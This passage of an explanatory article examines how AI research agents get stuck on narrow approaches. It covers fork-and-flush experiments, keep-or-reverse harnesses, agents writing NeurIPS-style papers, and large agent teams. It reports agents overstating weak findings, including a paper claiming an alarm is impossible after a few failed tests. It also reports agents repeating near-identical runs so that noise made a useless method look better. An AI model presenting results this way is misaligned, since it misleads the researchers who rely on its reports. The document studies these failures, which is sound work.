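| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 | 0.16 |

Scores on each task are scaled from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best, which makes a tiny improvement look as important as a large one. On a task about placing relay stations, the average raw score rose only from 72.59 to 72.81, while on AHC014 it rose from 23.7 to 57.5. The AHC014 baseline covers seven of the eight single runs, and its best score is 39.4, so it apparently leaves out the 59.8 mentioned above. Including that score would raise the single-run average to about 28, still less than half of fork-and-flush's 57.5.

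Fork-and-flush had the best average on 12 of the 13 tasks, with about five runs on each. On the first contest problem, it mainly prevented bad runs. The average rose from 84.3 to 92.8 and the standard deviation fell from 13.3 to 3.4, but the best single run did not use fork-and-flush. A developer who can make only one attempt would probably still choose the method.

The exception was a code-breaking task with 200 puzzles, where uninterrupted runs solved 155 on average and fork-and-flush runs solved 145. The puzzles came in ten families of increasing difficulty, so working steadily on one approach may have been more effective than searching for a new one.

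### Why neither half is enough

Cai and colleagues also tested copying and clearing separately on 11 of the tasks.

| | Chat history kept | Chat history cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Four copies, best one kept | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The two changes look about equally useful on average, but copying helps more consistently. Copying alone beat the single run on 10 of the 11 tasks, usually by a little, while clearing alone beat it on six and did worse on five. An agent with no memory of its earlier reasoning may find a better approach or a worse one, and if it is the only agent, the harness has no other agent's work to continue from. On AHC014, clearing alone scored 23.0 and copying alone 24.6, about the same as a single run, while the combination more than doubled the score. On another contest problem, clearing alone beat the combination by 160.8 to 129.7, so the full method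 isn't always the best choice.

A run on the shape-packing task shows how the combination can work. After the harness cleared the history, three of the four copies stayed almost exactly where the leader had been on the map. In its first submission, the fourth moved 43 times as far as a typical step (10 times as far on the second version of the map). The harness kept this copy, and the run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. In other runs, no copy left its cluster and the final score was still higher than those of the single runs, so such jumps can't explain the whole improvement.

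Telling an agent to explore made no detectable difference. Half of the copies got an instruction to choose a different approach, even if results got worse at first. These copies won 46 percent of 178 rounds, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The selection rule may have worked against them, since an approach that starts badly has only 6 percent of the budget to catch up.

The harness already condensed long conversations into summaries, but this did not get the runs out of their clusters either. A similar method had helped GPT-5.6 Sol in ARC-AGI-3, where the agent's earlier conclusions were mostly about fixed rules and so stayed true. In open-ended design work, a summary can also keep the agent committed to an approach it should reconsider. Removing past results from the prompt made the chemistry agents' choices less clustered.

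*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Zaharia, 2026) found that agents also get stuck when they work in teams and build on each other's solutions. As the history grew, the agents made fewer and smaller edits. Periodically discarding everything except the best solution improved results on four tasks by up to 15 percent over parallel agents and up to 39 percent over a single agent.

Cai tested an automatic trigger that clears the history when progress stops, but it failed in 15 of 25 runs. Tiny improvements kept resetting its timer, so the runs used up their budgets before it fired. A fixed schedule avoids this problem because it does not depend on the agent or the harness detecting that the agent is stuck.

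### Will better models remove the variation?

Cai and colleagues expect the differences between runs to persist as models improve, because developers will keep moving to harder tasks. Results differ most on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, since runs all succeed when a task is easy and all fail when it is far too hard.

To test this, the researchers gave three small Qwen models logic puzzles of increasing size. The score $h$ was 0 for random guessing and 1 for matching a good conventional solver. Scores varied most between runs when the average was almost exactly one half, which the researchers take as a sign that the runs were exploring different ideas.

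The peak has a simpler explanation, however. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and their average is $a$, the standard deviation cannot exceed

$$\sqrt{a(1-a)},$$

which is largest at $a = 0.5$ and falls to zero at both ends. Runs that differed only by luck would tend to produce the same curve. The prediction about future models may well be right, but this experiment adds little support for it.

### A harness that only climbs

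Some of the narrowness comes from the harness, the software around the model. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent for about ten weeks as it designed an image-recognition network. The harness kept a change if it improved accuracy and reversed it otherwise, so if a change helped only in combination with a second one, the harness reversed it before the agent could try them together.

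The first change that the harness kept produced about 80 percent of the total gain on the first set of images. A later stretch of 29 experiments produced only six small improvements. In the last two phases of the project, the agent only proposed extensions of the current best design and never returned to one it had abandoned. In its notes, it called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then it proposed another variation on the same design.

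Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the keep-or-reverse rule, but they did not run the agent without it, so they could not separate its effect from the model's own tendencies. When people gave the agent access to research papers and permission to change the code more freely, the share of experiments that altered the code, and not just its settings, rose from 5 to 76 percent.

A harness can also push agents to search more widely. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) describes two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Their ten best designs included all four of the main network types they tried. But the harness filtered out near-duplicates, and the agents chose from 120 possible combinations of major components. Li's main evidence is that the choice of components explains 94 percent of the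 variation in results. Agents could produce that figure without searching widely, because it measures how much the choice matters.

### Research questions without a score

Many research questions have no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on two such questions, which researchers supplied from their own unpublished papers. One question was whether developers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns users when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

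Each agent had $3,000 for model calls, additional credits for experiments, and six days, including an extension. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

Agents in trial runs had committed to an approach too early, so Kirgis and colleagues set aside 48 hours for exploration. The agent could not start writing during that time unless a second AI agent judged that it had explored enough. In the personality project, the agent planned to spend 42 hours testing three methods. It quickly got some positive results with the first, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

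The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had sought could not exist, and it never changed direction in the roughly 110 hours left before the original deadline. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, so each hasty rejection left them with less interesting ones.

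An agent that permanently rejects ideas after small tests can fail in the same way as a greedy algorithm that abandons a good option because of unlucky early results. Running the agent for more days doesn't help if it never tests those ideas again.

The authors of the original papers rejected both results.

| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
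| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, objected that a few failed attempts could not show that every such alarm would fail. Both reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. The agents had also done all the programming and run hundreds of experiments, so they were able to test these hypotheses, but they gave up on them too easily.

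The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approaches. But the agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and the agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They rarely gave the problem to helper agents with no knowledge of the failed attempts, although they could have. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

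A software fault forced the harness to restart the conversation 14 times in the alarm project and 5 times in the personality project, which accidentally tested the effect of clearing the chat history. Each time, the harness pointed the agent back to its project files. Neither agent reconsidered its approach. This fits Cai's finding that clearing alone is unreliable, because there were no competing copies to choose from and the files still contained the old plan.

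Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen solution properly. Its paper also lacked a new contribution. An agent can fail by testing many ideas too weakly as well as by settling on one too soon.

It is hard to say from only two questions how common these failures are or what causes them. The team disagreed about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to abandon an idea. The task may also have contributed, because the agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.8.

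*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports another test from October, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to invent a training method and achieved 15 percent of the gain from a recent human one. The test does not help to settle the cause, and Owen and Bye do not attribute the shortfall to narrow search. Newer models that already knew the human method also fell short of its gain, so carrying out an idea was a problem as well as finding one.

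### Ten thousand agents

In the same year, large teams of agents solved famous open problems. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Their proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A team's success may seem surprising if single agents search so narrowly.

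Numbers can make up for a great deal. If each run has an independent probability $p$ of finding the right approach, the probability that at least one of $N$ runs finds it is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If a single run's chance of success, $p$, is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one run succeeds is about 10 percent with 100 runs and more than 99.99 percent with 10,000. Each run can explore narrowly, as long as the runs start in different places.

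Exploring this way also takes a lot of agent time. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work. With that much work, they could have produced the proof even if each agent explored inefficiently.

On an equal budget, the best of four shorter runs by Cai's agents averaged 0.54, only slightly above the 0.47 average for one long run. A developer could instead pay for four full-length runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of the four would be about one standard deviation above the average. On the first contest problem, that best score would be about 98, better than fork-and-flush's 92.8 but at four times the cost. On AHC014, it would be only about 33, far below fork-and-flush's 57.5. More runs are a poor substitute for fork-and-flush if hardly any of them get near a good solution.

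The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but copies of one model share its training and blind spots. If there is a 50 percent chance that a problem needs an idea no copy would ever try, even an unlimited number of copies would fail half the time.

How alike the copies are depends on the model. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found that models without reasoning proposed a narrow range of research ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range. Cai's eight runs settled in five clusters, so they differed, but some duplicated each other's work. The company Prime Intellect reports that no run produced a fundamentally new method in its own tests, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

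The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method used in the Navier–Stokes case after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started with a promising direction, and their success is weaker evidence that a large team of agents can find one on its own.

### When nothing can pick the winner

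Parallel runs are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. In the Navier–Stokes case, a computer could check the proof, so one correct proof was enough and the failed attempts wasted only computing time. Cai's scoring programs played a similar role, but they could only rank solutions, not determine whether a better one existed.

If scores are noisy, the best of many runs may just be a lucky one. In Epoch AI's test, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs, so random variation made a useless method look better. If ten runs of the same method have normally distributed scores, the best will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. With a hundred runs, it will be about 2.5 above, although the method hasn't improved. A developer can correct for this by testing the winner again on fresh data, which takes more compute.

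Open research questions usually lack even a noisy score, so someone has to judge the results. Evans had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers. Automated judges, including leading language models, agreed only weakly with these ratings. A small model trained on the ratings did better, nearly matching the consistency of human reviewers, so automated judgment may improve.

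In Kirgis's experiment, the agents correctly rejected every draft when they reviewed their own work. But both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the agents would have recognized a good one. A reviewer that rejects everything cannot help choose among a hundred drafts. One outside AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

Copying is also much easier on a computer than elsewhere. Fork-and-flush only needs to duplicate a folder, and the harness can delete the failed versions. A laboratory would need four samples and four sets of chemicals to continue an experiment in four ways from the same point, and a company can't make four copies of a customer or a live website.
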